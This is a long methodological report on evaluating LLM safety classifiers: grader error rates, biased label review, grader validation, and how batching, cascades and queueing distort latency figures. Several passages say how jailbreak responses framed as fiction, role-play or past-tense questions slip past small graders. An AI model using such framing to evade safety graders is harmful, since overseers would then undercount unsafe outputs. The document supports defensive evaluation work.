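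The same problem affects claims that a grader's errors make a result conservative. *SARSteer* (2025) presents a defence for LLMs that take audio input. In a check of 500 responses, its grader flagged 43 of the 314 that people called safe and missed only 3 of the 186 they called unsafe. The paper concludes that its results, if anything, understate the defence's benefit. That follows if the false positive rate is the same with and without the defence. If the defence replaces long, easily misread answers with short refusals, some of the measured benefit comes from fewer false positives.

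### When the classifier and the grader share blind spots

Mistaken reference labels, like missing ones, usually lower a good classifier's score but raise it if the classifier makes the same mistakes. Suppose the grader wrongly labels 40 of the 300 unsafe prompts in the constructed mixed set as safe. The table shows the classifier's results at the strict threshold when those errors are unrelated to its own, and when they all fall on prompts it also missed.

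| Grader's errors | Recall | FPR | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 5.0% | 83.5% |
| 40, unrelated to the classifier's | 80.0% | 9.1% | 77.8% |
| 40, all on prompts the classifier missed | 92.3% | 4.7% | 89.7% |

The grader is equally accurate in the last two rows, so evaluators cannot tell from its overall error rate which way it biases F1. The classifier and the grader are likely to make the same errors if the classifier learned from the grader's labels, or if both learned from the same dataset. If they are the same model with the same threshold and input, they agree on every item and the classifier scores 100%.

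*Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Abdulkadir, 2025) tested several combinations of safety instructions and filters around a small LLM. The same classifier replaced responses it judged harmful with a standard refusal and then counted how many of the final responses were harmful. If it cannot recognise some kind of malware, it lets the code through and counts it as safe. Abdulkadir lists this double use as a limitation and recommends a separate model or human evaluation.

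Judging by the study's own numbers, the classifier also seems to have made the opposite error, counting refusals as successful jailbreaks. Without the filter, it counted 98% of 50 jailbreak attempts as successful. With a filter that replaced every response scoring 0.5 or higher with a standard refusal, it still counted 90%. If the metric also used a cut-off of 0.5 or higher, all of those successes must be standard refusals, because every response left in place had scored below 0.5. The classifier reads the prompt together with the response, so a hostile prompt may have been enough to make it flag a refusal, an error that a person reading the outputs would have noticed immediately.

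A second grader with different training can reveal such errors. In *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) altered the internal features of LLMs to weaken their refusals. Strong alterations produced incoherent text, which the main grader, a version of Llama Guard, often labelled unsafe. On the smallest LLM, a second grader, trained to judge whether a response carries out the harmful request, agreed with the main grader about as often as expected by chance. A human audit also supported the finding that the main grader was flagging incoherent text. Human checks remain necessary even when two graders agree, because both can make the same mistake.

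### Relabelling only the classifier's failures

When a classifier disagrees with a benchmark, the benchmark is sometimes wrong. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on a prompt classifier from Astroware AI, makes a reasonable case that this happens often. Annotators apply broad harm categories to ambiguous prompts, and cautious annotators tend to label doubtful ones harmful. Its examples of prompts mislabeled as harmful include requests for a joke about men and for a plan for world domination.

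The developers reviewed 1,420 of their classifier's apparent failures against their written safety policy. They judged 77% of the misses and 3% of the false alarms to be mistakes in the benchmark's labels. After they corrected those labels, the smaller model's F1 rose from 90.9% to 95.3% and its miss rate fell from 9.5% to 3.1%. They published both sets of figures. They call the corrected ones a conservative lower bound because they still counted ambiguous cases as failures and had not reviewed every failure.

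But they reviewed only the failures. Such a review can turn errors into correct answers but never the reverse, so it can only raise the score. On the constructed mixed set, 77% of the 60 misses is 46 prompts, and relabelling them as safe lifts F1 from 83.5% to 90.7%. Deciding by coin toss whether to relabel each of the 60 misses and 35 false alarms would lift it to about 91.5%.

If annotators label too many harmless prompts as harmful, they will also have done so for some prompts that the classifier flagged. Those currently count as true positives, though they are really false alarms. Suppose 10% of the true positives are really safe and 2% of the true negatives are really unsafe. Correcting these labels as well removes the whole gain:

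| Labels used for the constructed mixed set | Recall | FPR | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80.0% | 5.0% | 83.5% |
| 46 misses relabelled safe | 94.5% | 4.7% | 90.7% |
| Mistaken true positives and true negatives also relabelled | 88.9% | 7.8% | 83.4% |

Some of the labels that *HaloGuard 1.0* agreed with may also be wrong, at an unknown rate, so its true F1 could be above or below the original figure. The review also favours the classifier, because it applied the same safety policy that the developers used to generate the training data. Some of the "mistakes" may be differences in definition. Under that policy, an abusive insult is safe because it does not ask the LLM for anything harmful, while the ToxicChat benchmark is about toxic language. Competing classifiers were scored on the original labels, so only the 90.9% is comparable with their results.

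To review labels fairly, evaluators draw a random sample from each of the four cells of the confusion matrix. The reviewers see neither the original label nor the classifier's output, and they apply a definition of "unsafe" that the evaluators fixed in advance. The evaluators then use the share of mislabelled items in each sample to estimate how many there are in the whole cell, and correct every classifier's score in the same way.

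The true negatives need the largest sample because there are so many of them. If reviewers read 100 of the 665 in the constructed example and find two that are unsafe, the 95% interval for the mislabel rate runs from 0.2% to 7.0%. That uncertainty alone means the corrected F1 could be between about 78% and 85%.

### Graders that miss harmful answers

The MLCommons grader flags too much, but some other graders miss nearly all harmful answers. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) had eight LLM graders label the same responses as refusal, evasion, compliance with the harmful request, or gibberish. Of 900 responses from Google's Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.1 8B labeled none as compliance, while the reference grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labeled 128 and Claude Opus 5 labeled 179.

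Llama 3.1 8B nevertheless agreed with the reference grader on 78.0% of the responses, but a rule that called every response a refusal would have agreed on 71.6%. Llama's compliance counts also cannot be corrected, because a grader that never reports compliance has a recall and an FPR of zero, and the correction formula then divides zero by zero.

Three other small graders, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, made the same kind of error, mostly by labelling compliance as evasion. The grading instructions described evasion as deflecting into fiction, role-play or educational overviews without harmful detail. Many of the attacks put harmful answers in those forms, and Bin Safi suggests that the small graders responded to the form and overlooked the detail. On requests phrased as questions about the past, the reference grader labelled 63 answers compliant, and Llama 3.1 8B labelled none of those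 63 compliant. Size alone does not explain the failure, since a grader with 21 billion parameters found slightly more compliance than a 117-billion-parameter model from the same family.

If such a grader supplied the reference labels, a good classifier would look overcautious. Suppose the grader labelled only 30 of the mixed set's 300 unsafe prompts as unsafe, and the classifier caught 24 of those 30 at the strict threshold. The classifier's other 216 correct flags would count as false alarms, raising its apparent FPR from 5% to 26%. In a test of an LLM's own safety, the same grader would find almost nothing wrong.

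Bin Safi proposes publishing how often each grader used each label, a check that needs no human labels. A grader that labelled 180 responses as evasions and none as compliance deserves a closer look even without other graders to compare it with. When several graders have read the same responses, evaluators first drop any grader that agrees with the reference less often than a rule that always gives the reference's most common label. The check then flags any remaining grader that uses a label at most a third as often as the grader that uses it second most, provided that label covers at least 10% of responses. If the check had dropped no graders and used the most frequent user of each label for comparison, it would have flagged a sound grader because another grader labelled 48% of responses as compliance.

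The check detects when a label has nearly disappeared, but it can miss a large undercount. Human annotators put compliance at 28.2% on the Gemma responses, while the reference grader put it at 14.9% on the same items. The human sample was small, equivalent to about 33 independent responses, so its estimate could be off by 15 points. If the estimate is right, the reference grader misses about half of the compliance and still passes the check.

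### How to validate a grader

Evaluators should test a grader on the kind of text it will grade. Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026), in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, compared GPT-5 with human labels on 1,250 prompts and the responses to them, each judged in four harm categories. On prompts, GPT-5 had 82% precision and 92% recall. On responses, precision fell to 23% and recall to 48%. Its accuracy on responses was still 93.4% because only about 3% of the labels were "unsafe", but answering "safe" every time would have given 97.1%.

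A useful check therefore reports recall as a share of the unsafe responses and FPR as a share of the safe ones. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) had two experts label 270 responses and reports a false-positive rate of 3.7% and a false-negative rate of 9.6% for its grader, but it divides both error counts by all 270 responses. Its other results imply that about 195 were unsafe and 75 safe, so the grader missed about 13% of the unsafe responses and flagged about 13% of the safe ones. The paper treats its attack success rates as lower bounds because misses outnumbered false alarms in this sample. But a grader with equal error rates would overstate the success of any attack that works less than half the time.

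The people who label the sample should not know which system wrote a response or what the grader decided, as in *SARSteer*'s check. At least two of them should independently label some of the same responses, because a test cannot show that a grader is more accurate than the labels it is tested against. In Maple and colleagues' sample, nine reviewers labelled the same 40 responses and agreed closely on the final verdict, but one person labelled the other 819. Hu and colleagues had two annotators label 571 of their 1,250 records and settled disagreements with two more reviewers. One of the original annotators then used the resulting guidance to label the rest.

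Evaluations should keep ambiguous items in the count. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two people labeled 240 responses, and only 132 were clearly safe or clearly harmful. GPT-4o matched the human label on 103 of those 132 (78%), but this figure leaves out the hardest cases.

Unsafe responses are often rare, so evaluators may sample the responses that the grader flagged at a higher rate than the rest. They must then weight the results to correct for this. Suppose a grader flags 100 of 1,000 responses, and people label 50 flagged and 50 unflagged ones. They find 40 unsafe responses among the flagged and 5 among the unflagged. The raw counts give a recall of 40/45, or 89%, and an FPR of 10/55, or 18%. But each flagged response in the sample represents 2 responses, and each unflagged one represents 18. The weighted counts are 80 unsafe responses among the flagged and 90 among the unflagged,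 which give a recall of 47% and an FPR of 2.4%.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes dividing the human labels between safe and unsafe responses so that the corrected rate has the narrowest confidence interval. When the true unsafe rate is 10%, most of the labels should go to safe responses, because an error in the grader's false positive rate shifts the corrected rate nine times as much as an equal error in its recall.

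Finally, evaluators should report error rates for each attack type and each system, since an average can hide a grader's complete failure on one attack. This takes many labels. The 859 responses in the MLCommons sample cover 120 combinations of attack and LLM, so each combination has only about seven responses. Pooling responses across LLMs gives about 86 per attack. If half of those are safe, the FPR for an attack has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. That is precise enough to reveal a grader that fails outright, but not to correct its results accurately.

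## Why batch-averaged time understates the wait

A safety classifier delays every request it checks, so developers publish its speed alongside its accuracy. A claim of "5 ms per prompt" could be a request latency, meaning that a user waits 5 ms for a verdict, or an amortised latency, meaning only that a computer processed 1,000 prompts in 5 seconds.

### How batching separates the two figures

Most classifiers run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations in parallel. One short prompt leaves much of the chip idle, so the software often groups prompts into a batch and processes them in a single pass. A larger batch takes longer, but each extra prompt adds less time than it would take to process alone.

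In a constructed example, a batch of n prompts takes 16 + 4.5n milliseconds. One prompt alone takes 20.5 ms, and a batch of 32 takes 160 ms, an average of 5 ms per prompt. But all 32 verdicts arrive at the end of the batch, so no request waits less than 160 ms.

In live use, requests must also wait for the batch to fill. If 100 requests arrive per second at even intervals, the first request in each batch waits 310 ms for the other 31 and then 160 ms for processing, a total of 470 ms. The last to arrive waits 160 ms. The mean wait is 315 ms, which is 63 times the amortised figure. At 10 requests per second, the mean wait grows to 1.7 seconds and the longest to 3.3 seconds. The amortised latency is still 5 ms, because it doesn't count the time before processing starts.

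The server could instead process whatever is waiting as soon as the GPU is free. At 100 requests per second, this produces batches of two or three prompts:

| Constructed example, 100 requests per second | Amortised latency | Mean wait | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for a full batch of 32 | 5 ms | 315 ms | 470 ms |
| Process whatever is waiting | 10 ms | 42 ms | 54 ms |

The smaller batches double the amortised latency but cut the mean wait by 87%. An evaluator who chose between these two settings by amortised latency would pick the one with much longer waits.

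This mistake is easy to make when running an accuracy test. The test script has every prompt from the start, so its batches are always full, and dividing the total running time by the number of prompts gives a speed figure with no extra work. The figure correctly describes how fast the script ran, but not how long a user waits, because a user's request does not arrive together with 31 others.

### Throughput and waiting time in measured data

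*Opir* (Stepanov and Smechov, 2026) presents a family of small safety classifiers and compares their speed with that of larger guard models. It reports median latency and, separately, throughput, measured in texts processed per second. Dividing one second by the throughput gives the amortised latency. The table shows the results for 1,024-token texts, with NVIDIA's 8-billion-parameter Nemotron Safety Guard as the comparison.

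| Model | Texts per second | Amortised latency | Median latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opir-edge | 499.49 | 2.0 ms | 9.25 ms |
| Opir-edge-multilang | 306.81 | 3.3 ms | 15.60 ms |
| Opir-multitask-multilang | 123.67 | 8.1 ms | 13.30 ms |
| Opir-multitask-large | 50.51 | 19.8 ms | 25.65 ms |
| Nemotron Safety Guard | 62.19 | 16.1 ms | 97.63 ms |

Opir-edge is 8 times as fast as Nemotron on amortised latency and 10.6 times as fast on median latency. Comparing Opir-edge's amortised latency with Nemotron's median would make Opir-edge look 49 times as fast, while comparing Opir-edge's median with Nemotron's amortised latency would make it look only 1.7 times as fast.

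Stepanov and Smechov keep the two measures separate, but they overstate their results in another way. They describe all four Opir models as at least ten times faster than Nemotron at the median, but their table supports this only for Opir-edge. The other three are between 3.8 and 7.3 times faster. Opir-edge also has the lowest average F1 of the 11 systems on their safety benchmarks, 62.4%. Opir-multitask-large nearly matches Nemotron's accuracy (80.5% against 80.6%) and is 3.8 times faster.

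The batch sizes are unknown because the hardware and serving settings are missing from the benchmark log. The throughput tests must have processed several texts at once, though, because at 9.25 ms each, Opir-edge could handle only about 108 texts per second one after another, far fewer than the 499 reported. The median latencies are therefore distinct from the batch-averaged times per text. But they may have been measured on an otherwise idle machine, in which case waits under heavy traffic would be longer.

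Amortised latency can't be converted into waiting time with a fixed factor, because the ratio between them changes with text length. For Opir-multitask-large, the median latency is 7.5 times the amortised latency on texts of 64 tokens, but only 1.3 times on texts of 1,024 tokens. Between those lengths, its median latency rises by 21% while its throughput falls by 86%. Batching probably helps much more with short texts because one short text leaves most of the GPU idle, while one long text uses nearly all of it.

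Models can also rank differently on the two measures. Nemotron processes more texts per second than Opir-multitask-large, but its median latency is almost four times as long.

### The mean over a cascade

Averaging over requests can mislead even without batching. In a cascade, a fast model classifies the easy cases and passes the hard ones to a slower model. The detector in *Gate AI* works this way, and about 90% of requests need only the first stage. Its median latency is 53 ms and its 90th percentile is 60 ms, but its 95th percentile is 571 ms. Few requests take close to the mean of 104 ms.

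Goehausen and Sousa rank their detector, Gate, first on mean latency, ahead of Lakera Guard at 140 ms. That ranking depends on how many requests reach the second stage. If second-stage requests average about 563 ms, as the published mean implies, Gate's mean would exceed 140 ms once 17% of requests needed that stage instead of 10%. Traffic with a larger share of ambiguous prompts could raise the mean that much and hardly change the median.

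The comparison has other weaknesses. Lakera's 140 ms is an average of six published measurements that range from 51 to 305 ms, and the source papers do not specify whether these are means or medians. Goehausen and Sousa timed each stage of their detector separately on warmed-up servers, then combined the times according to how often requests reach each stage. They did not model queues during traffic bursts. Without percentiles for the competitors, nobody can tell whether Gate's slowest 5% of requests wait longer than Lakera's.

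Even a percentile can hide the slow stage if slightly fewer requests reach that stage than lie above the percentile. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), a paper on a guardrail for AI agents, sets a target of less than 100 ms at the 90th percentile. Its own classifier meets the target, at 57 to 61 ms under loads of 5 to 50 requests per second. Gate's cascade would also meet it, at 60 ms, although roughly one request in ten takes over half a second.

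The more checks a task requires, the more likely it is to reach the slow second stage at least once. If an agent makes ten guarded calls, each with an independent 10% chance of reaching that stage, the chance that at least one does is 65%. The mean is useful for estimating the total delay, which averages 1.04 seconds for ten calls in sequence.

A cascade's mean latency also depends on how common unsafe requests are, as precision does. In *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested a cascade for models that read both images and text. A probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, checks each request in 0.234 ms and sends those it flags to a full safety check that takes 95.8 ms. The cascade's reported latency on one benchmark was 22.6 ms, which implies that about 23% of requests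 went to the full check. Roughly three quarters of requests therefore took 0.2 ms and the rest about 96 ms.

On its own, the probe had a recall of 41.3% and a false positive rate of 3.0% on that benchmark. If it kept those rates on traffic with 1% unsafe requests, it would flag about 3.4% of requests, and the mean latency would fall to about 3.5 ms. Flagged requests would still take 96 ms each, and nearly nine in ten of them would be safe.

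A single model can also have a long tail of slow requests. One version of *Reflex-Guard* (2026), a classifier for prompts, has a median end-to-end latency of 40.85 ms and a mean of 53.17 ms, but 1% of its requests take at least 325.80 ms. The times of its separate components add up to 37.97 ms, which is less than the median.

### Cost shared with the main model

An LLM computes activations at every layer as it processes a prompt. A probe can be very fast because it only does a short calculation on some of these activations. The time this calculation adds is the probe's marginal latency. If the activations have no other use, the operator must run the LLM just to produce them, and the time for both steps is the standalone latency.

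Llorente-Saguer measured the marginal and standalone latency of a probe that detects harmful intent. The probe added 4 ms to a pass the LLM was already making, but took 26 ms on its own. Separate safety classifiers with 7 to 9 billion parameters took 50 to 90 ms. The probe is therefore about 12 to 23 times as fast as the classifiers by marginal latency, and about 2 to 3.5 times as fast by standalone latency.

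These ratios are rough because the probe ran on a laptop GPU and the classifiers on a faster desktop one, which makes the probe look slower than it would on equal hardware. But most of the study's LLMs have only 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters. A standalone probe on a larger LLM would take longer because the operator would have to run that whole model to get the activations.

Marginal latency is the right figure for an operator who can read the LLM's activations and would have processed the same text anyway. An operator who uses an LLM through a commercial service usually cannot see the activations, and would have to run a second model to use a probe. When a probe on the main LLM blocks a prompt, it also saves less computation than a separate input guard would, because the LLM has already computed the activations the probe uses.

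Zhang and colleagues' probe takes 0.234 ms, which makes it 409 times as fast as the independent safety check. In a separate test of the whole system, the probe added 0.36%, or about 0.24 ms, to the 68.0 ms that the model takes to process its input, so the two measurements agree. But if an operator had to run the 68 ms pass only for the probe, the total would be about 68.2 ms, and the probe would be just 1.4 times as fast as the safety check.

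The competing method may also be able to reuse computation. When the safety check reused the model's existing computation on the image, its latency fell from 95.82 ms to 45.27 ms, which reduces the probe's speed advantage from 409 times to 193 times. A fair comparison gives both methods the same access to shared computation and also reports their accuracy. With the same model on unseen images, the full safety check had higher recall than the probe on both benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues caution that low latency shows that a method is feasible, not that it is reliable.

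### Dividing the wait by the length of the answer

Developers of LLM serving software often divide latency by the number of tokens in the response. Agrawal, Kedia and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Systems*, argue that this can hide delays that users notice. The measure they criticise most, normalised latency, is

(T_s + T_p + T_d) / N_d,

where T_s is the time a request spends waiting to start, T_p the time to process the prompt, T_d the time to generate the response, and N_d the number of tokens generated.

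In their example, two users each wait 10 seconds before the system starts on their requests. It then generates 10 tokens for one user and 1,000 for the other, at 20 ms per token. Ignoring the time to process the prompts, the normalised latencies are

(10 + 0.2) / 10 = 1.02 seconds per token

(10 + 20) / 1,000 = 0.03 seconds per token.

Both users waited 10 seconds before any text appeared, but the user with the longer response appears to get service 34 times as fast because the same delay is spread over more tokens.

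Agrawal and colleagues found the same effect when they tested two serving systems, vLLM and Sarathi-Serve, on summaries of scientific papers. With vLLM, 60% of requests waited more than 25 seconds to start, but a plot of normalised latency barely showed the difference between the systems. They also reviewed the evaluations of 12 published systems and judged that nine used normalisation in a way that could obscure such problems.

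Leaving out the initial wait does not solve the problem. The average time per token after generation starts can be the same for a system that produces text smoothly and one that alternates between bursts and long stalls. Which system looks faster can also depend on the percentile reported. In a test of speculative decoding, where a small model drafts tokens for a larger one to check, the technique reduced the median time per token by a factor of 1.3 but increased the 99th percentile by a factor of 1.16.

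Some safety classifiers check a response as the LLM writes it, so their developers also report time per token. The monitor in *ADTGuard* (2026) adds about 2.3 ms per generated token, or 1.2 seconds for a 512-token response and 2.4 seconds for a 1,024-token response. A user who reads the text as it appears may not notice the delay, but a program that needs the complete response has to wait the full added time. *ADTGuard* also reports the added time relative to the whole request, which makes the total easier to judge.

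For a classifier that returns one verdict per prompt, evaluators usually divide processing time by the number of prompts. This amortised time hides even more than normalised latency does, because it excludes time spent in the queue. If a backlog held every batch in the constructed example for 10 seconds, each user would wait more than 10 seconds, but the amortised latency would still be 5 ms. Agrawal and colleagues accept that normalised figures have uses, but want evaluators to examine raw waiting times as well.

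### When amortised time is the right number

Amortised latency is a suitable measure when nobody is waiting for an individual verdict. A developer who filters a training dataset or labels last month's conversations wants to know when the whole job will finish. Stepanov and Smechov list such offline analysis among the intended uses of their models. At the measured throughputs, filtering 10 million texts of 1,024 tokens would take 5.6 hours with Opir-edge, 45 hours with Nemotron and 55 hours with Opir-multitask-large. Nemotron would finish sooner than Opir-multitask-large, even though a user would wait almost four times as long for a single verdict from Nemotron.

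Amortised latency also gives the cost per item, provided the GPU stays busy. Suppose the GPU in the constructed example costs $2 an hour. Running full batches of 32 back to back, it processes 720,000 prompts an hour at $2.78 per million. If only 100 requests arrive per second, it handles 360,000 an hour, and the cost doubles to $5.56 per million. At that rate, waiting for full batches lowers amortised latency but makes users wait longer, and it saves no money because the operator pays for the same GPU hours either way.

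Capacity planning needs both measures. At an amortised latency of 5 ms, one GPU appears to handle 200 prompts per second. But if the operator promises a verdict within 100 ms, batches of 32 are too slow because each takes 160 ms. A request that arrives just after a batch starts must wait for that batch and then for its own, so each batch can take at most 50 ms. That allows seven prompts per batch and about 147 evenly spaced requests per second, roughly a quarter fewer than 200. Agrawal and colleagues define capacity this way, as the highest request rate a system can sustain while meeting its latency limits.

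## How to measure and report latency

To find out how long users will wait, evaluators time individual requests, first on an idle system and then under traffic like that in deployment. The steps, in order, are:

1. Define the events that start and stop the clock.
2. Fix the hardware, the software settings and the input lengths.
3. Run some warm-up requests and discard their times.
4. Wait for the GPU to finish before stopping the clock.
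5. Time single requests on an otherwise idle system.
6. Time requests that arrive at realistic intervals, at several rates.
7. Report percentiles beside the accuracy of the same configuration.

### Where the clock starts and stops

An input guard's latency should cover the time from when the system has the whole prompt until it can act on the verdict, including text preparation, queues and network time. *Persona Guardrail* describes a system that the ride-hailing company Uber runs in production. It checks both the request and the agent's response, and the user waits for both checks because each must finish before the next step.

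Some systems start the LLM and the input guard together and hold back the LLM's output until the guard's verdict arrives. The guard then delays the response only if it is slower than the LLM's first output. Evaluators can report this smaller delay alongside the guard's own latency, but not in place of it, because the delay also depends on the LLM.

Adding up the times of separate components underestimates how long users wait. In *Reflex-Guard*, the components of the logistic regression version take 37.97 ms, but whole requests take 53.17 ms on average. The paper attributes the gap to data conversion, irregular GPU scheduling and automatic memory clean-up. Developers can still use component times to find what to speed up. Converting the prompt into a list of numbers takes 35.27 ms and classifying it only 2.70 ms, so a faster classifier would reduce latency very little.

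### Hardware, inputs and warm-up

The same change in hardware can slow one classifier and speed up another. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, 2026) reports the latency of small classifiers on a desktop processor, first with all 12 threads and then with two virtual cores. With two virtual cores, median latency rose from 128 to 179 ms for the largest model but fell from 0.39 to 0.28 ms for the smallest.

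Evaluators should report how many tokens the classifier processed, because the name of the dataset alone does not determine input length. In *Identifying and Mitigating Systemic Measurement Bias in Production LLM Inference Benchmarks*, Chandrasekar and Kramberger (2026) sent 3,000 requests from the same public dataset with two benchmarking tools. One tool's requests contained 702,412 input tokens and the other's contained 1,052,100, because the tools shorten and sample prompts differently.

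Evaluators should also measure latency at several prompt lengths. *Etalon* (Agrawal, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) found that the time an LLM needs to process a prompt grows roughly with the square of its length. It therefore sets a separate target for each length, using a curve fitted to the times of a few requests on an idle system. The same method suits safety classifiers, which do little except process their input. Reasonable test lengths are 400 and 1,400 tokens, close to the median and the 90th percentile of prompts in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of chatbot conversations.

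Many LLM-based classifiers put the same policy text before every prompt, and serving software can process that text once and reuse the stored result. Evaluators should leave this caching on if the deployed system uses it. But if they time the same prompts repeatedly, the software may also reuse stored results for the prompts themselves, which would rarely happen in real traffic.

The first requests after a server starts are slow because the software is still compiling GPU code and allocating memory. *Reflex-Guard* discards 10 warm-up requests. *ADTGuard* discards 10 for each method, GPU and length setting, which is safer because a new input length can trigger more set-up work. If an operator shuts down idle servers, some users will encounter these slow requests, so evaluators should report their latency separately.

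A program sends work to the GPU and moves on to its next instruction while the GPU is still calculating. If that instruction stops the clock, the measured latency covers only the time taken to send the work. *ADTGuard* copies each decision back to the main processor and waits for the GPU to finish before stopping the clock. In the PyTorch library, `torch.cuda.synchronize()` makes the program wait. If latency hardly changes between short and very long inputs, the evaluators may have left out this wait.

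### Single requests and realistic traffic

The simplest client, called a closed-loop client, sends a request, waits for the answer, and then sends the next one. It measures latency on an idle system correctly, but it never creates a queue, because it stops sending whenever the server slows down.

Suppose a server handles one request at a time in 20 ms and freezes once for 2 seconds during a 100-second test. A closed-loop client, which waits for each response before sending the next request, completes about 4,900 requests. Only one is slow, so the 99th percentile latency is 20 ms. If instead 25 requests arrive every second regardless of the freeze, 50 arrive while the server is frozen and another 50 arrive before it clears the backlog. The median is still 20 ms, but the 99th percentile is about 1.5 seconds.

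To measure this, the client must send requests on a schedule that does not depend on the answers, and count each wait from the moment the request was due. The intervals should also be irregular, as in real traffic. If requests arrive at random, at an average of λ per second, and the server handles them one at a time, the mean wait before processing is

W = λE[S²] / (2(1 − ρ)),

where S is the processing time, E[S²] is the average of its square, and ρ is the share of time the server is busy. At 40 requests per second, the constructed server is busy 80% of the time, and the mean wait is 40 ms on top of the 20 ms of processing. At 49 per second, it is 490 ms. With evenly spaced requests, nobody would wait at either rate.

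Because of the squared term, a few slow requests lengthen the wait for all the requests behind them. In the Gate cascade, about one request in ten takes roughly ten times as long as the others. If one machine ran both stages and handled requests one at a time, its queueing delays would be about three times as long as those of a classifier that took the cascade's mean time on every request.

Some tools keep a fixed number of requests in progress instead of sending them on a schedule. With four in progress, the constructed server would never appear to take more than 80 ms, although at 60 arrivals per second its real queue would grow without limit. Chandrasekar and Kramberger criticise this method for hiding the delays that uncontrolled traffic causes. The method is appropriate if the deployed system limits the number of requests in the same way. A closed-loop client is also appropriate for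 a single program that waits for each verdict before requesting the next.

MLPerf Inference, a hardware benchmark from MLCommons, has separate scenarios for different kinds of load. Its single-stream scenario sends one query at a time. Its server scenario sends queries at random times and finds the highest rate at which the system still meets a latency limit. Its offline scenario supplies all the data at once and measures throughput. Safety classifier evaluations could use the same three names, so that readers know which kind of load produced a figure.

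### When the client causes the delay

A closed-loop client understates the latency of a busy system, while an overloaded client overstates it. Many benchmarking tools send every request and record every reply from a single Python process. Python's global interpreter lock normally allows only one thread in a process to run Python code at a time, so these tools can use little more than one processor core. Replies that arrive while the tool is busy wait inside the client, and the tool counts that wait as server latency.

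Chandrasekar and Kramberger apply the queueing formula above to the client. Here λ is the rate at which tokens arrive from the server, and S is the time the client takes to record one. As the client nears its limit, 1 − ρ approaches zero and the wait grows without bound. To prevent this, they divide the work among k processes, so that each receives only 1/k of the tokens and stays well below its limit.

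The test used a simulated server that added no processing time of its own, so nearly all the measured latency came from the client. Two single-process tools reached only 146 and 443 requests per second against a target of 1,000. Single-process tools added between 8 ms and 58 seconds of delay, while the multi-process tool Inference Perf added 0.63 ms.

Chandrasekar and Kramberger helped develop Inference Perf, so they were testing their own tool. But k6, an independent load tester written in a language without Python's lock, also sustained 5,000 requests per second, which supports their explanation. The lock cannot explain all of the differences between tools, because the two single-process tools both had it and still differed threefold on the same machine.

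The problem should be smaller for most safety classifiers, because a classifier may return a single word. In the simulated test, each response had 200 tokens, so the client had to record 200,000 tokens per second. When Chandrasekar and Kramberger tested complete replies instead of streams of tokens, all four tools in that comparison sustained 1,000 requests per second. But a small client machine can fail at a much lower request rate. On an entry-level cloud machine with a target of 100 requests per second, a single-process tool reached 39 and Inference Perf reached 65.

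Chandrasekar and Kramberger recommend that evaluators check their client by comparing the rate at which it actually sent requests with the intended rate, and by recording how late it sent each one. The median and the 90th and 99th percentiles of that delay should all be under 1 ms. Evaluators can also point the client at a dummy server that answers "safe" immediately. Any latency they then measure, apart from network time, comes from the client.

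### How many requests a 99th percentile needs

On average, one request in 100 is slower than the true 99th percentile. A test of 100 requests has a 37% chance of including no request that slow, and then even the slowest measured time is below the true value. The table gives 95% intervals from the binomial distribution, which hold for any latency distribution as long as the requests are independent.

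| Timed requests | Expected number above the true 99th percentile | Where the true value lies |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | above the 4th-slowest time, with no upper limit |
| 1,000 | 10 | between the 17th- and 4th-slowest times |
| 10,000 | 100 | between the 121st- and 81st-slowest times |

A thousand requests are a reasonable minimum for estimating the 99th percentile of latency, and 10,000 are better if the slowest times vary widely. The 95th percentile needs about a fifth as many. Slow requests tend to cluster, since one freeze delays everything in the queue, so evaluators should spread the test requests over several runs.

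*Reflex-Guard* timed 100 prompts, so the logistic regression version's 99th percentile of 325.80 ms depends on the slowest one or two. The means also appear unstable. In one table, the mean end-to-end latency is 54.88 ms with the LightGBM classifier and 69.81 ms with HistGradientBoosting. In another, the means are 65.24 ms and 52.87 ms, which reverses the order. If these figures come from separate runs, 100 prompts were too few to rank the two versions.

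### Classifiers that run during generation

For a classifier that checks a response as the LLM writes it, evaluators should report the time added to the whole request. With a 1,000-token prompt and a 1,024-token response, the monitor in *ADTGuard* increased the total time by 12.36%, from 19.32 to 21.71 seconds.

The experiment ran 20 harmless prompts five times each, with and without the monitor, on the same GPU. It fixed the response length and let the monitor raise alarms without stopping the LLM, because cutting responses short could have made the monitor appear to save time. The 95% interval for the added time is narrow, at 2.32 to 2.34 ms per token, but it reflects only the variation between those prompts. The measurements excluded network time and the conversion of text into tokens, and the system handled one request at a time.

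The percentage also depends on the speed of the LLM, which took about 19 ms per token here. If faster serving software halved that time and the monitor still took as long, the overhead would be about 25%. Evaluators should therefore report the added seconds as well as the percentage.

A user who reads the response as it streams also cares about when the first text appears. The monitor delayed the first token from 104 to 127 ms. An output guard that checks only complete responses would hold back the whole response for about 19 seconds on the same request, even if its own check took only 50 ms.

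Chandrasekar and Kramberger recommend dividing the total request time by the number of output tokens. This is the normalised latency that Agrawal and colleagues criticise for hiding long waits, so it should not replace the total request time.

### Accuracy and latency from the same configuration

Developers often speed up a classifier by quantising it (storing its parameters with fewer bits), which can change its verdicts. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues trained a small generative model whose macro-F1 (the average F1 over seven harm categories) was 0.503 at full precision and 0.467 in the 8-bit version that they timed. They report both scores and plot the lower one against that version's median latency of 128 ms.

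Their DistilBERT classifier had a macro-F1 of 0.500 and a median latency of 24 ms. The generative model appears to match that score at full precision, but the version they timed scores lower and takes five times as long. Reporting the full-precision score with the timed version's latency would have made the generative model seem slower but equally accurate.

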